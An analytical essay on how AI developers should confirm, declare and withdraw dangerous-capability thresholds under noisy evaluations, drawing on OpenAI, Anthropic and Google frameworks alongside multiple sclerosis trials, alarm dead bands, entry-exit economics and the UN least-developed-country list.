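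It makes sense to require more than one fast generation, because the interval between two releases is a noisy measure of the pace of research, just as a single score is a noisy measure of ability. A company might finish two models four weeks apart because the first was late, or because it had just opened a large data centre.

Anthropic instead applies its minimum of three model generations to the baseline, the old pace that the new one must double, so that one unusually quick or slow generation can't set the standard. Doubling means making two years' worth of progress in one year, so on a literal reading Anthropic would need a full year to observe it. But the condition also applies if the company only expects a doubling, in which case it doesn't have to wait. The acceleration must also look likely to increase further if the trend continues, which would exclude a brief surge.

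The May 2026 essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's clause takes effect too late. It assumes that research jumps to five times its old speed and must stay there for six months before the clause applies. The essay estimates that roughly three years' worth of progress would accumulate in that time. The calculation actually gives two and a half years (5 × 6 = 30 months), including six months of progress that would have happened anyway. A three-month wait would allow 15 months of progress. The essay adds that the speed-up would probably not stop at five, so even more progress would accumulate during the wait. It contrasts the clause with Anthropic's lower multiple of two. However, waiting to observe a doubling for a full year would still allow two years of progress, so much of Anthropic's advantage comes from being able to act on an expected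 doubling.

OpenAI's other route to Critical is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which the framework calls the leading indicator. The sustained speed-up is the lagging indicator. If OpenAI established that it had such an agent, it could not delay the declaration for several months to see whether research sped up. The three-year estimate therefore applies only if the leading indicator has failed to give a warning.

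The lagging indicator could quite plausibly come first, because thousands of agents that are each somewhat worse than the best human researchers might together speed up research fivefold. The essay dismisses the leading indicator as late too, because it requires a model that is already better at AI research than the best people. But the leading indicator still comes earlier than months of results from such a model, especially if experiments need so much computing power that research speeds up slowly at first.

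The stronger objection is that nobody can tell when a model has met the leading indicator. OpenAI's framework gives no test for a superhuman research scientist and doesn't specify which parts of a scientist's work the agent must do better. Without that guidance, the people applying the rule would probably rely on the observed speed-up, the clause that takes months, and lose the early warning. The model may still be protected during some of this delay, since OpenAI also requires additional safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical.

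The lower High threshold is also meant to give earlier notice, and its definition has no persistence condition. OpenAI describes High as a milestone by which the company must have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, calls that threshold "not too high" and says models below it are not frightening in this respect. That view is compatible with the essay's, because a reasonable lower threshold doesn't ensure that the higher one gives timely notice.

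### Measuring an acceleration

The essay on OpenAI's red line also argues that the speed-up can't be measured, and that a fivefold acceleration "might already be inside our measurement uncertainty". It cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient, which has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (presumably the doubling time). It adds that Epoch's own researchers called the evidence "pretty shoddy", and that recent gains have come from training after the initial phase, which is even harder to measure.

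The essay's own figures suggest that the claim is too strong for a fivefold change. A fivefold speed-up would shorten the middle of the interval from about 8 months to 1.6 months, far outside the interval. A developer would have to compare two uncertain rates, one before the speed-up and one after. If both were as uncertain as Epoch's estimate, and independently so, a measured fivefold speed-up would be compatible with a true one of about 2 to 11 times, a range that excludes the possibility of no change. A measured doubling would be compatible with anything from a slight slowdown to a speed-up of 4.5 times. The uncertainty is therefore a more serious problem for Anthropic's threshold, which the essay presents as the better one. A lower multiple gives an earlier warning but is harder to distinguish from noise. Estimates based on only a few months of data would be less certain than Epoch's,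 so even a fivefold speed-up could be hard to establish in practice.

As a replacement, the essay proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as assessed by an independent body. Two months is meant to be roughly the time a good researcher would need, without AI, to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. This threshold is more definite than "superhuman", but METR can't currently measure it. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, and METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours. The proposal also has no persistence requirement, so one noisy estimate could stop a company's research. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the halt would come one doubling too early or too late. The essay assumes a doubling time of about 3.5 months, so the halt would be mistimed by more than half the length of the six-month wait the essay objects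 to.

OpenAI later proposed basing shared thresholds on perplexity, but perplexity has limits as the missing measure of progress. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second limitation is a problem for the Critical threshold because the framework's only example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, which are both reasoning models. Outsiders also can't check the published perplexity figures, because OpenAI calculated them on its internal code.

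### Confirmed worsening in multiple sclerosis

Developers have made too few declarations to show how often a confirmed one later turns out to be temporary or wrong. Medicine has much better records of a similar problem in multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system in which disability can build up permanently but also rises and falls with relapses. Doctors score disability on the Expanded Disability Status Scale, which runs from 0 to 10, and two doctors, or the same doctor on two occasions, may score the same patient differently. A drug trial lasting two or three years is too short to show whether a patient's worsening is permanent, so trials usually count it only if the higher score is still there 3 or 6 months later.

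Kalincik, Cutter and colleagues (2015), in *Defining reliable disability outcomes in multiple sclerosis*, tested how well such confirmation works. They used the records of 16,636 patients, covering 112,584 patient-years, and compared 48 definitions of worsening. The definitions differed in the starting score, the size of the increase, the length of confirmation, and whether the increase had to last for the rest of the record. Where they required confirmation, every score during the period had to stay high, and so did the first score after it. For patients with at least five more years of records, the researchers then checked how many confirmed events later reversed. To count as a reversal, the improvement itself had to last at least 3 months. Under the definition that gave the most lasting results, they found:

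| Length of confirmation | Events that reversed within five years |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 30% |
| 6 months | 26% |
| 12 months | 20% |
| 24 months | 11% |

Longer confirmation periods clearly helped, but doubling the period from 3 to 6 months removed only 4 percentage points. This may be partly because half of the gaps between visits were longer than 6.6 months, so the same follow-up visit would often satisfy both rules. A 24-month rule would typically involve about four further scores, so some of its advantage may come from taking more measurements rather than from waiting longer.

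Relapses produce something like the shared errors in the worked example. Two scores a few months apart can both be high because the patient is still recovering from a relapse. Kalincik and colleagues accepted a confirming score only if the doctor recorded it more than 30 days after the start of a relapse, and many events still reversed. Waiting longer helps in this disease because relapses fade, but an AI developer that waits a year and then reuses an unsuitable set of test tasks may repeat the original error exactly.

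The comparison is also imperfect because many of the reversals were real recoveries, in patients who had got worse, as their doctors recorded, and later improved. The trials still count these as errors because they use confirmed worsening to estimate permanent disability. An AI developer would have to distinguish a declaration that was wrong when made from a successor that is truly weaker, and the 30% figure combines the two.

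Two other findings apply more directly to AI models. Patients who had more frequent visits had more recorded worsening and also more reversals, although requiring a longer confirmation period weakened the link between visit frequency and reversals. The six versions stalled at 48 show the same effect, because each extra measurement near the line is another chance for a temporary crossing. Larger increases in disability were also less likely to reverse. A developer might therefore treat a score far above the line as stronger evidence than one that only just reaches it, whereas the counting rules treat both scores the same.

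Requiring longer confirmation reduced the number of events detected. Across all 48 definitions, the rate ranged from 0.41 to 1.14 events per patient in ten years, and the length of confirmation affected it most. Some events went uncounted only because the patient's records ended before the confirmation date. Kalincik and colleagues concluded that extending confirmation to 12 or 24 months would reduce sensitivity only slightly, and recommended it. That conclusion is better suited to researchers reviewing years of records than to a company that has to decide on security this month.

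Later practice has not settled on one confirmation period. The European Medicines Agency recommends at least 24 weeks between measurements, according to *Greater sensitivity to multiple sclerosis disability worsening and progression events*. *The predictive value of serum neurofilament light chain levels beyond MRI measures* (2026) accepts confirmation at the next visit, which amounts to a two-consecutive rule. Other criteria can also improve reliability. *Defining secondary progressive multiple sclerosis* used the records of 17,356 patients to compare 576 definitions of the onset of a later, steadily worsening phase of the disease. The best definition needed only 3 months of confirmation, but it also required the patient's score to rise, without a relapse, by an amount that depended on the starting score.

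The strictest version appears in *Neurofilament Light Chain Concentration in the Prediction of Treatment Response* (2026), which counts worsening only if it is confirmed over at least 6 months and then lasts for the rest of the patient's record. Nobody could apply that rule while scores were still being collected, because a later score could always cancel the event. For improvement, the study instead requires confirmation over at least 9 months.

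## Using different levels for declaring and withdrawing

A persistence rule governs when a declaration begins but doesn't keep it in place afterwards. Under a two-level rule, the developer declares the threshold reached when a score is at or above an upper level and withdraws the declaration only when a later score falls below a lower level. A score between the two levels leaves the status unchanged.

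The rule comes from engineering. A Schmitt trigger is an electronic circuit that turns a wavering voltage into a clean on or off signal. It switches on when the input rises past one voltage and off only when the input drops past a lower one, so ripples smaller than the gap have no effect. Industrial alarms work the same way; a pressure alarm might sound at 100 units and stay on until the reading falls below 95. Engineers call this 5-unit gap the dead band.

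### Two levels in the worked example

The six scores were 40, 51, 46, 54, 49 and 58, and true capability passed 50 at version 4. Suppose the developer declares at 50 and withdraws below 45. The 51 at version 2 leads to a declaration two versions early, which stands because no later score falls below 45. If the developer instead declares at 55 and withdraws below 50, the first score high enough is the 58 at version 6. Again there is no reversal, but the declaration comes two versions late.

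Those scores are only one random draw, so the next table gives the probabilities across all possible draws, assuming the same true capabilities, a standard error of 5 points and independent errors.

| Declare at | Withdraw below | First declaration in the example | False declaration by version 3 | No declaration by version 4 | A declaration withdrawn by version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Version 2 (withdrawn twice) | 48% | 22% | 44% |
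| 50 | 45 | Version 2 | 48% | 22% | 15% |
| 50 | 40 | Version 2 | 48% | 22% | 3% |
| 52.5 | 47.5 | Version 4 | 25% | 46% | 16% |
| 55 | 50 | Version 6 | 11% | 70% | 15% |
| 55 | 45 | Version 6 | 11% | 70% | 3% |

The width of the band affects how often a declaration is withdrawn. A 5-point band cuts the chance of a withdrawal from 44% to about 15% wherever the band lies, and a 10-point band cuts it to 3%. The position of the band affects which error the developer is likely to make. Raising the upper level from 50 to 55 makes a false declaration much rarer but a late one much more common. The band from 47.5 to 52.5 happens to give the right answer on the example's scores, but it would have missed the crossing at version 4 nearly half the time.

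Reducing the withdrawal level doesn't change the false declarations or the delay in this table, but it makes a developer less likely to withdraw a declaration when a successor really is weaker. If the successor's true capability is 47, a developer with a single level at 50 withdraws the declaration 73% of the time. This falls to 34% with a withdrawal level of 45, and to 8% with a level of 40. A developer that had declared too early would also carry the extra duties for longer.

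### Setting the width from the standard error

Alarm engineers judge a dead band by its false alarm rate, its missed alarm rate and its detection delay. The standard calculation treats the alarm as a system with two states and asks how often it moves between them. For a model line whose true capability stays put, let a be the chance that a score reaches the upper level and b the chance that a score falls below the lower one. Over a long run, the status has to switch on as often as it switches off, which gives

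share of versions with declared status = a / (a + b)

This share is the false alarm rate if true capability is below the threshold, and the remainder, b / (a + b), is the missed alarm rate if it is above. The average number of tests up to and including the first declaration is 1/a. The next table applies these formulas to two model lines, one whose true capability stays at 48 and one whose true capability stays at 52, with a threshold of 50.

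| Declare at / withdraw below | False alarm rate at 48 | Missed alarm rate at 52 | Average tests to declare at 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 34% | 34% | 1.5 |
| 50 / 45 | 56% | 11% | 1.5 |
| 52.5 / 47.5 | 29% | 29% | 2.2 |
| 55 / 50 | 11% | 56% | 3.6 |

A band that lies wholly below the threshold makes the status steadier, but it raises the false alarm rate from 34% to 56% when a model line stalls just short of the threshold. The rate rises because a declaration caused by a lucky score stays in place longer.

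The same reasoning gives a width. Withdrawals happen at an average rate of ab / (a + b) per version, and the rate is highest when true capability sits in the middle of the band, where a and b are equal. If the developer will accept at most one withdrawal every N versions even in that worst case, the band needs a width of

width = 2 × standard error × Φ⁻¹(1 − 2/N)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the bell-curve function Φ, turning a probability back into a distance in standard errors. With N = 4 the width is zero, so a single level can produce a withdrawal every four versions. With N = 20 the width is 2 × 5 × 1.28, or about 13 points, which is more than four versions' worth of progress in the example. A band of that width centred on 50 would put the upper level at 56.4, which true capability doesn't reach until version 6.

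A developer can narrow the band by counting only the error that changes between versions. In the earlier split, 4 points of error came from the tasks and 3 from the runs. If all versions share the task error, only the 3 points go into the formula and the width falls to about 8, although no choice of width corrects the shared error.

A developer has reason to fix the width of the dead band in advance instead of recalculating it for each release, since it could otherwise pick a width after seeing the score. Naghoosi, Izadi and Chen, in *A Study on the Relation between Alarm Deadbands and Optimal Alarm Limits*, also prefer a fixed band for factories, where the noise changes as a plant moves between modes of operation. They estimate one band for each measurement from historical data, partly because operators are unlikely to accept one that keeps changing. An AI developer has far less history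 to work from and would have to estimate the error mostly from repeated runs and different sets of tasks.

The width of the dead band can differ between thresholds. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* describes an industrial alarm specification in which an alarm can have one dead band for its "High" limit and another for "HighHigh". Engineers can also set an alarm to return to an unacknowledged state, as if it had just gone off, when it stays active too long. A similar feature would suit capability declarations, because a score inside the band preserves the old status without adding much evidence for it. A developer could require a review of any declaration that has been maintained only by such scores for, say, a year.

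### When switching is costly

The alarm formulas justify a band by noise in the measurements. Economists reached a similar rule for a firm that measures everything perfectly but finds it expensive to change course. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, analysed a firm that can pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it, while the price of its product follows a random walk, so that past prices don't reveal which way the next change will go. The best policy is a pair of trigger prices:

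entry trigger > variable cost + interest on the entry cost

exit trigger < variable cost − interest on the exit cost

Suppose a unit costs 10 to make, and interest adds 1 per unit for the cost of entering and 0.5 per unit for the cost of leaving. If prices never changed, the firm would enter at any price above 11 and leave at any price below 9.5. When prices are uncertain, the price must rise further above 11 before the firm enters and fall further below 9.5 before it leaves. By waiting, an idle firm avoids paying to enter just before prices fall. An active firm tolerates some losses to avoid paying to leave and then paying again to return. Dixit found the gap between the two prices was significant even when the sunk costs were small.

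Changing a declared status also takes work in both directions, since a developer that withdraws a declaration has to revise the arrangements it made and explain the change. If a model line kept moving above and below a threshold, perhaps because its running costs kept changing, the developer would have a reason to use different levels for declaring and withdrawing even with a perfect test.

The economic argument's assumptions only partly fit capability declarations. Capability has mostly risen from one flagship model to the next, rather than following the random walk that the argument assumes. An active firm that expected prices to rise would stay in the market longer, so an upward trend favours an even lower level for withdrawing. The more serious mismatch is that Dixit's firm loses its own profits while it waits to enter, whereas much of the harm from a late declaration would fall on people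 outside the company. A developer that considered only the consequences for itself would set the upper level too high. The argument therefore supports a gap between the levels, but it does not show that the developer should wait for a score above the threshold before declaring.

Later work also limits the result. The usual analysis requires that a firm not recover more on leaving than it paid to enter. Zhang (2015), in *Entry-exit decisions with implementation delay under uncertainty*, removed this restriction and found that there may then be two trigger prices for entry. Weeds (1999) found that a firm whose research project has unpredictable outcomes may abandon the project while it still expects a profit. Uncertainty about the research itself can therefore remove the reluctance to leave that Dixit found.

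### The United Nations list of least developed countries

The United Nations combines two levels with repeated reviews when it decides which countries count as "least developed". Listed countries get trade preferences and other support reserved for them. Joining the list is comparable to declaring a capability, since it brings protections into force. Leaving the list, which the UN calls graduation, is comparable to withdrawing a declaration.

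A committee reviews the list of least developed countries (LDCs) every three years. The United Nations' *Identification of Eligible Countries* gives the 2024 levels for joining the list, and *The LDC category as of January 2025* (2025), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, gives the levels for leaving it.

| | To join the list | To leave the list |
|---|---|---|
| National income per person | $1,088 or below | $1,306 or above |
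| Human assets index (health and education) | 60 or below | 66 or above |
| Economic and environmental vulnerability index | 36 or above | 32 or below |
| Measures a country must meet | All three | At least two |
| Reviews at which it must meet them | One | Two in a row |
| When the change takes effect | Immediately | After a preparatory period, normally three years |

A country must meet three measures to join the list and two to leave it, which makes leaving harder than it would be under a symmetrical rule. A country stops qualifying to join as soon as one measure improves past the joining level, so a symmetrical rule would remove it at that point. As an exception, a country can graduate on income alone if its income is more than three times the ordinary level for leaving (above $3,918 in 2024) and looks sustainable. According to the UN Committee for Development Policy's *Handbook on the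 Least Developed Country Category* (2024), the asymmetry is intentional and prevents frequent moves in and out because of short-term fluctuations. A country that meets the criteria for leaving at one review but misses them at the next has to start counting again.

A country must meet the criteria for leaving at two reviews in a row. Zambia met them for the first time in 2021 but no longer met them in 2024, so it stayed on the list. The United Nations' *Previous Triennial Reviews and Graduation Decisions* records that Angola met the criteria for the second time in a row in 2015, and the General Assembly decided that it would leave in February 2021. That month the Assembly gave it three more years to prepare. Angola was still on the list when the 2024 review found that it no longer met the criteria. Its two successful reviews had not established a lasting improvement, and the long preparation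 time did more than the two-review rule to prevent a premature graduation.

The committee also uses judgement. In 2018, Nepal and Timor-Leste both met the criteria for the second time in a row, but the committee doubted that their progress would last and put off its decision. By 2024, Timor-Leste had fallen back below the criteria. Nepal had not, and the committee had recommended its graduation in 2021, three years later than it could have.

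The handbook lists seven graduations up to April 2024, and none of those countries later rejoined. This is weak evidence for the two-level rule, because there are only seven cases and a country can't join without its government's consent. Zimbabwe, for example, met the criteria for joining at five reviews between 2006 and 2018 and objected each time.

Bangladesh shows how long a cautious exit can take. It first met the criteria for leaving in 2018. By the 2024 review it was well past all three levels, with an income of $2,684 per person, a human assets score of 77.5 and a vulnerability score of 21.9, according to Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment*. The UN had already moved its exit from 2024 to 2026 because of the pandemic. The General Assembly then postponed it to November 2029 at the government's request, as *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by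 3 years* (2026) reports. Bangladesh will leave at least 11 years after it first qualified. Its exporters faced an average tariff of 12.5% once it left, so they had a strong interest in delay.

An AI developer's interest usually runs the other way, because a declared threshold brings duties rather than trade preferences. Rules that make withdrawal hard would have to hold against the company that applies them. The UN's requirement of two consecutive reviews could help here. Suppose the developer in the worked example declares on one score of 50 or more but withdraws only after two scores in a row below 45. The chance of a withdrawal over the six versions falls from 15% to about 1.5% if errors are independent, while the chance of a false declaration stays at 48%. (Conservationists likewise wait before moving a species to a lower category of threat.)

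### Google's alert thresholds

Google's alert thresholds serve a different purpose, which is to allow for progress before the next full assessment. Google sets each one below a "critical capability level", its term for a level of ability that could lead to severe harm. Both the threshold and the critical level apply as capability rises, so the gap between them does not prevent reversals of a declaration.

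The worked example shows how large such a gap might need to be. Suppose the developer carries out a full assessment at every second version, and wants a 90% chance of an alert from any model that could reach 50 by the next one. Capability rises by 3 points per version, so a model at 44 needs to set off the alert. Allowing for noise then gives

alert threshold = 50 − 6 − (1.28 × 5) = 37.6

Without the last term, the alert would be at 44, and a model with a true capability of 44 would trigger it only half the time. If progress doubled to 6 points per version, the alert would have to drop to 31.6. Under Google's framework, the company may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the pace of progress makes the "safety buffer" inadequate.

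In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, including biological and chemical weapons. An update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says these levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. A tracked level describes a lesser danger and has its own proportionate safeguards, whereas an alert threshold gives early warning of the severe danger.

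When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with internal and external experts "as needed", and forms a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards. But if Google judges the risk still acceptable and the model's capabilities "remain distant" from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. The framework does not define "distant".

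Such a clause is useful because tests can become too easy before models become dangerous, as Anthropic found when its models passed most of the quick biology tests. Staff who see an alert go off for every new model will eventually stop taking it seriously. A developer that switches to a harder test also needs a new alert score, because the old score would indicate a different level of capability on the new test.

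Yet a correct finding that one model is far from the critical level doesn't show that the alert threshold was in the wrong place. With the alert at 37.6, a model whose true capability is 35 would set it off 30% of the time by chance, and experts would rightly conclude that the model was five versions short of the critical level. If the developer then raised the alert to 44, a model at 35 would set it off only 4% of the time, but the chance of missing a model at 44 would rise from 10% to 50%. After a single false alarm, the developer would do better to retest the model and keep the threshold where it was.

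The clause also tends to push thresholds upwards. It applies only after an alert has gone off, so it prompts a review when an alert threshold is too low but not when one is too high. The provision about the pace of progress can correct a threshold that is too high, but only if the company notices the problem without an alert.

Recalibration needs evidence about the test as well as about the model that has just set off the alert. A developer might discover that the answers had leaked into the training data, or see a series of false alarms too long to blame on luck. Suppose five models that experts placed at about 35 all set off the alert. If each had an independent 30% chance of doing so, the chance of all five doing so would be only 0.2% (0.3⁵), and the developer would have good grounds to suspect its scale. The new threshold should still leave enough time before the next assessment, calculated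 in the same way as for the old one.

A developer can also check a new threshold by applying it to earlier models. The UN Committee for Development Policy (2023) did something similar after refining its indices, and kept the levels for joining and leaving the list because the refinements had not changed the overall distribution of scores around them. The committee also holds that refinements should not call its recent decisions into question. If a developer's revised threshold changed the result only for the model it was about to release, outsiders would have reason to suspect that the company had revised the threshold to avoid a warning.

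They may never find out, however. Google says it aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, which excludes a model judged "distant". The company could publish the old threshold, the new one and its reason for the change, and keep any safeguards the alert prompted until it has tested the model against the new threshold.

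## Assuming that capability does not fall from one version to the next

If a developer keeps lowering the score at which it withdraws a declaration, it will eventually never withdraw one, whatever later versions score. A rule with this effect is a latch. The usual argument for a latch is the monotonicity assumption, that a later version is at least as capable as an earlier one. Under this assumption, if version 2 could do the work, version 3 can too, so a low score for version 3 must be an error.

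A developer can also use the assumption to adjust scores that fall from one version to the next, since some of them must be wrong if capability hasn't fallen. Or it can skip a test whose result it believes it already knows. Skipping a test may leave a dangerous model without safeguards, whereas a latch may keep unnecessary ones in place.

### Latches and the highest score so far

In the worked example, a latch gives the same result as withdrawing below 45. The declaration at version 2 comes two versions early and then stands. The chance of a false declaration by version 3 is still 48%, because a latch affects only what happens after the first declaration.

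A latch is more harmful if progress stalls. Suppose every version has a true capability of 48. Each has a 34% chance of scoring at least 50 by luck, and the latch preserves any declaration that results. The chance that the model line carries a false declaration is 34% after one version, 72% after three and 92% after six.

In effect, a latch judges a model line by its highest score so far. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if each score is unbiased on its own. For n versions with the same true capability and independent errors,

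average excess of the highest score = standard error × c(n)

where c(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.85 for three draws and 1.27 for six. With a standard error of 5, the best of three scores will on average be 4.2 points too high, and the best of six 6.3 points too high. Steady progress reduces the excess because old scores soon fall behind. If each version gains 3 points, as in the worked example, the highest score exceeds the latest version's true capability by only about 2 points on average.

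The developer could compensate by requiring a higher score before declaring. To keep the chance of a false declaration to 10% over six versions if capability stayed at 48, it would have to require a score of 58.6. But if capability rose as in the worked example, the developer would have a 47% chance of not declaring by version 6, two versions after capability actually crossed the threshold.

Another remedy is to require confirmation before making a permanent declaration. In the example, a developer that requires two crossings in the last three versions and never withdraws a declaration declares correctly at version 4. The chance that it has made no declaration by version 6 is 11%. For the line stalled at 48, this rule lowers the chance of a false declaration within six versions from 92% to 54%, which is still high for a permanent status.

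The monotonicity assumption also supports latches less than it seems to. If version 3 is no weaker than version 2, then version 3's low score is evidence that version 2's high score was lucky. Suppose the developer knows that each version gains 3 points. Subtracting 3 from version 3's score of 46 gives a second measurement of version 2, 43, and averaging that with the original 51 gives 47. With no other information, adding the second measurement lowers the chance that version 2 was above the line from 58% to 20%.

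The same calculation puts version 3 at exactly 50, so it has an even chance of being above the threshold. The declaration was probably premature, but it may have become true since. A developer that hasn't ruled out the threshold for version 3 could reasonably keep the declaration in force out of caution. That reason doesn't depend on capability never falling.

A threshold that describes a past event, such as Google's acceleration level, needs no such assumption, and a latch would simply record the event.

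### Correcting scores that are out of order

Isotonic regression uses the monotonicity assumption to improve the estimates themselves. It finds the series of estimates that never falls and that lies as close as possible to the observed scores, by minimising

(score 1 − estimate 1)² + (score 2 − estimate 2)² + …

In practice, the developer goes through the scores in order. Wherever a score is lower than the one before it, the developer replaces both with their average. If that average is lower than the estimate before it, the developer averages all three, and so on until nothing is out of order. (If the scores differ in precision, the more precise ones should count for more in the averages.)

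In the worked example, the scores 51 and 46 are out of order, so each is replaced by their average, 48.5. Likewise, 54 and 49 each become 51.5. The next table compares the results with the highest score so far and gives the estimate the developer would have had for each version when it was the newest.

| Version | True capability | Score | Highest score so far | Isotonic estimate at the time | Isotonic estimate with all six scores |
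|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 45 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 48.5 |
| 3 | 48 | 46 | 51 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 51 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 54 | 49 | 54 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| 6 | 57 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

With all six scores, the estimates cross 50 at version 4, the correct version. Their typical (root-mean-square) error is 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the raw scores.

But the developer doesn't have all six scores when it has to decide. Working version by version, it declares at version 2, withdraws at version 3 when the estimate drops to 48.5, and declares again at version 4. The withdrawal at version 3 is correct, because true capability is still 48. The method also prevents the mistaken withdrawal at version 5, where the estimate is 51.5 despite the score of 49. A chart drawn afterwards would show a smooth rise that crosses the threshold once, and would not show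 the developer's reversal.

The estimate for the newest version follows a simple formula:

newest estimate = the highest of the averages of the last 1, 2, 3, … scores

At version 5, the last score is 49 and the last two average 51.5. Longer averages are lower, so the estimate is 51.5.

The formula shows that isotonic regression can't change the date of the first declaration. If the newest score is below 50 but some average that includes it is at least 50, the earlier scores in that average must have a mean above 50, and the developer would already have declared. The chance of a false declaration by version 3 therefore stays at 48%. The method affects only withdrawals, where it works like a two-level rule whose lower level depends on recent scores. After the 58 at version 6, for example, the declaration would stand unless version 7 scored below 39.

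Because the newest estimate can never be lower than the newest score, it is also too high on average, though by less than the highest score. For versions with equal true capability and a standard error of 5, the average excess is:

| Number of versions | Highest score so far | Newest isotonic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

A developer that assumes monotonicity should therefore prefer isotonic estimates to the highest score for estimating how capable its models are, for instance when judging how far away the next threshold is. Neither method corrects an error that all versions share.

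### Skipping tests

The monotonicity assumption justifies skipping a test only after a positive finding. If version 2 reached the threshold, the developer can treat version 3 as having reached it too, and the worst outcome if this is wrong is unnecessary safeguards. AI companies' policies also let developers skip tests after a negative finding. That depends on a different assumption, that the new version is not much more capable than the old one, and if this is wrong, the developer can miss that the new version has reached the threshold.

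OpenAI's framework allows both. It applies to a new or updated model only if the model could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report covers. Once OpenAI has safeguards for the High level in some area, a similar successor needs them but doesn't necessarily need a new test for that level. For negative findings, the framework's footnote covers models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from a model it found to be below High. Distilling means training a new, usually smaller model on a larger one's outputs, fine-tuning means training the same model further, and quantising means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory.

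Fine-tuning carries more risk than quantising or distilling because it is one of the main ways developers add abilities. Quantising rarely adds ability, and distilling usually produces a model weaker than the original. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained to find and exploit software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI found that Cyber did better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing. The footnote did not apply because Astra was already at Critical, but similar training could raise a model from just below High to High.

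As a safeguard, the framework does cover updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But someone has to notice the increase first, and running the test is the most reliable way to do that. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

Google has a more definite procedure. When it finishes a round of training after the initial phase, it checks for a "material capability change" since the last fully assessed checkpoint (a saved version of the model). It considers the model's origin, size, type and general benchmark results, and may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Without the lighter tests, Google could miss a narrow gain, such as one in cyber attack skills, because general benchmarks may not detect it.

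Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required comprehensive testing if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had been through such testing. Either of two numerical triggers met this standard. One was a fourfold gain in "effective compute" on automated tests in risky areas, meaning an improvement equal to training the earlier model with four times the computing power. The other was six months' worth of fine-tuning and better methods of drawing out a model's abilities, which Anthropic measured by the calendar because it had no better metric. A company officer could also order a test at any time. Otherwise, the policy required no further testing.

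The two triggers came at roughly the same interval. Anthropic's October 2024 estimates for computing power and algorithms combine to about 12-fold growth a year, and at that pace a fourfold gain takes between six and seven months. The current policy replaces these triggers with Risk Reports due every three to six months. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, time horizons would double twice in six months.

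The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relaxes some evaluation duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's, and the models must have no known differences that would foreseeably raise the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the code. The code is stricter than the companies' rules because it requires evidence that the new model is no more capable, whereas Google checks whether the new model is materially more capable.

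### How small steps add up

A rule for skipping tests depends heavily on which earlier model it uses for comparison. Suppose the developer in the worked example repeats its full test only after a gain of at least 5 points, and can measure gains accurately.

| Version | True capability | Gain over previous version | Gain over last fully tested version | Full test under the second comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
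| 1 | 42 | – | – | Yes |
| 2 | 45 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 48 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 51 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 54 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 6 | 57 | 3 | 3 | No |

If the developer compares each version with the one before, it always sees a gain of 3 points and never tests again after version 1, even though the model line gains 15 points and crosses the threshold. If the developer instead compares each version with the last one it fully tested, it tests versions 3 and 5 and can find the crossing one version late.

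Google's check, Anthropic's old triggers and the EU code all compare a new model with a fully assessed one, so small steps can't accumulate indefinitely. OpenAI's footnote is less clear. It refers to a model "previously determined" to be below High, but a model exempt from testing was never itself determined to be below High. On a strict reading, the exemption therefore doesn't extend to a further model fine-tuned from the exempt one, though a looser reading could let it pass down a long chain of fine-tuned models.

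Even with the right comparison, a single untested step can cross the threshold. In the example, an untested version can be up to 5 points better than the last tested one, so the developer should skip tests only if it has ruled out a true capability above 45. With 90% confidence and a standard error of 5, that requires a score of at most 38.6 (45 − 1.28 × 5), so version 1's score of 40 is too high. To deal with this problem, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let a model pass the comprehensive assessment only if it was unlikely to reach a threshold even after foreseeable improvements in the following months. If a model was barely below a threshold, the responsible officer could also limit further training to less than a fourfold gain until stronger safeguards were ready.

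Noise also affects the check that decides whether to test. If the two versions' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 7 points, and version 3's true gain of 6 points would be measured as 5 or more only 56% of the time. The check works much better if both versions attempt the same tasks.

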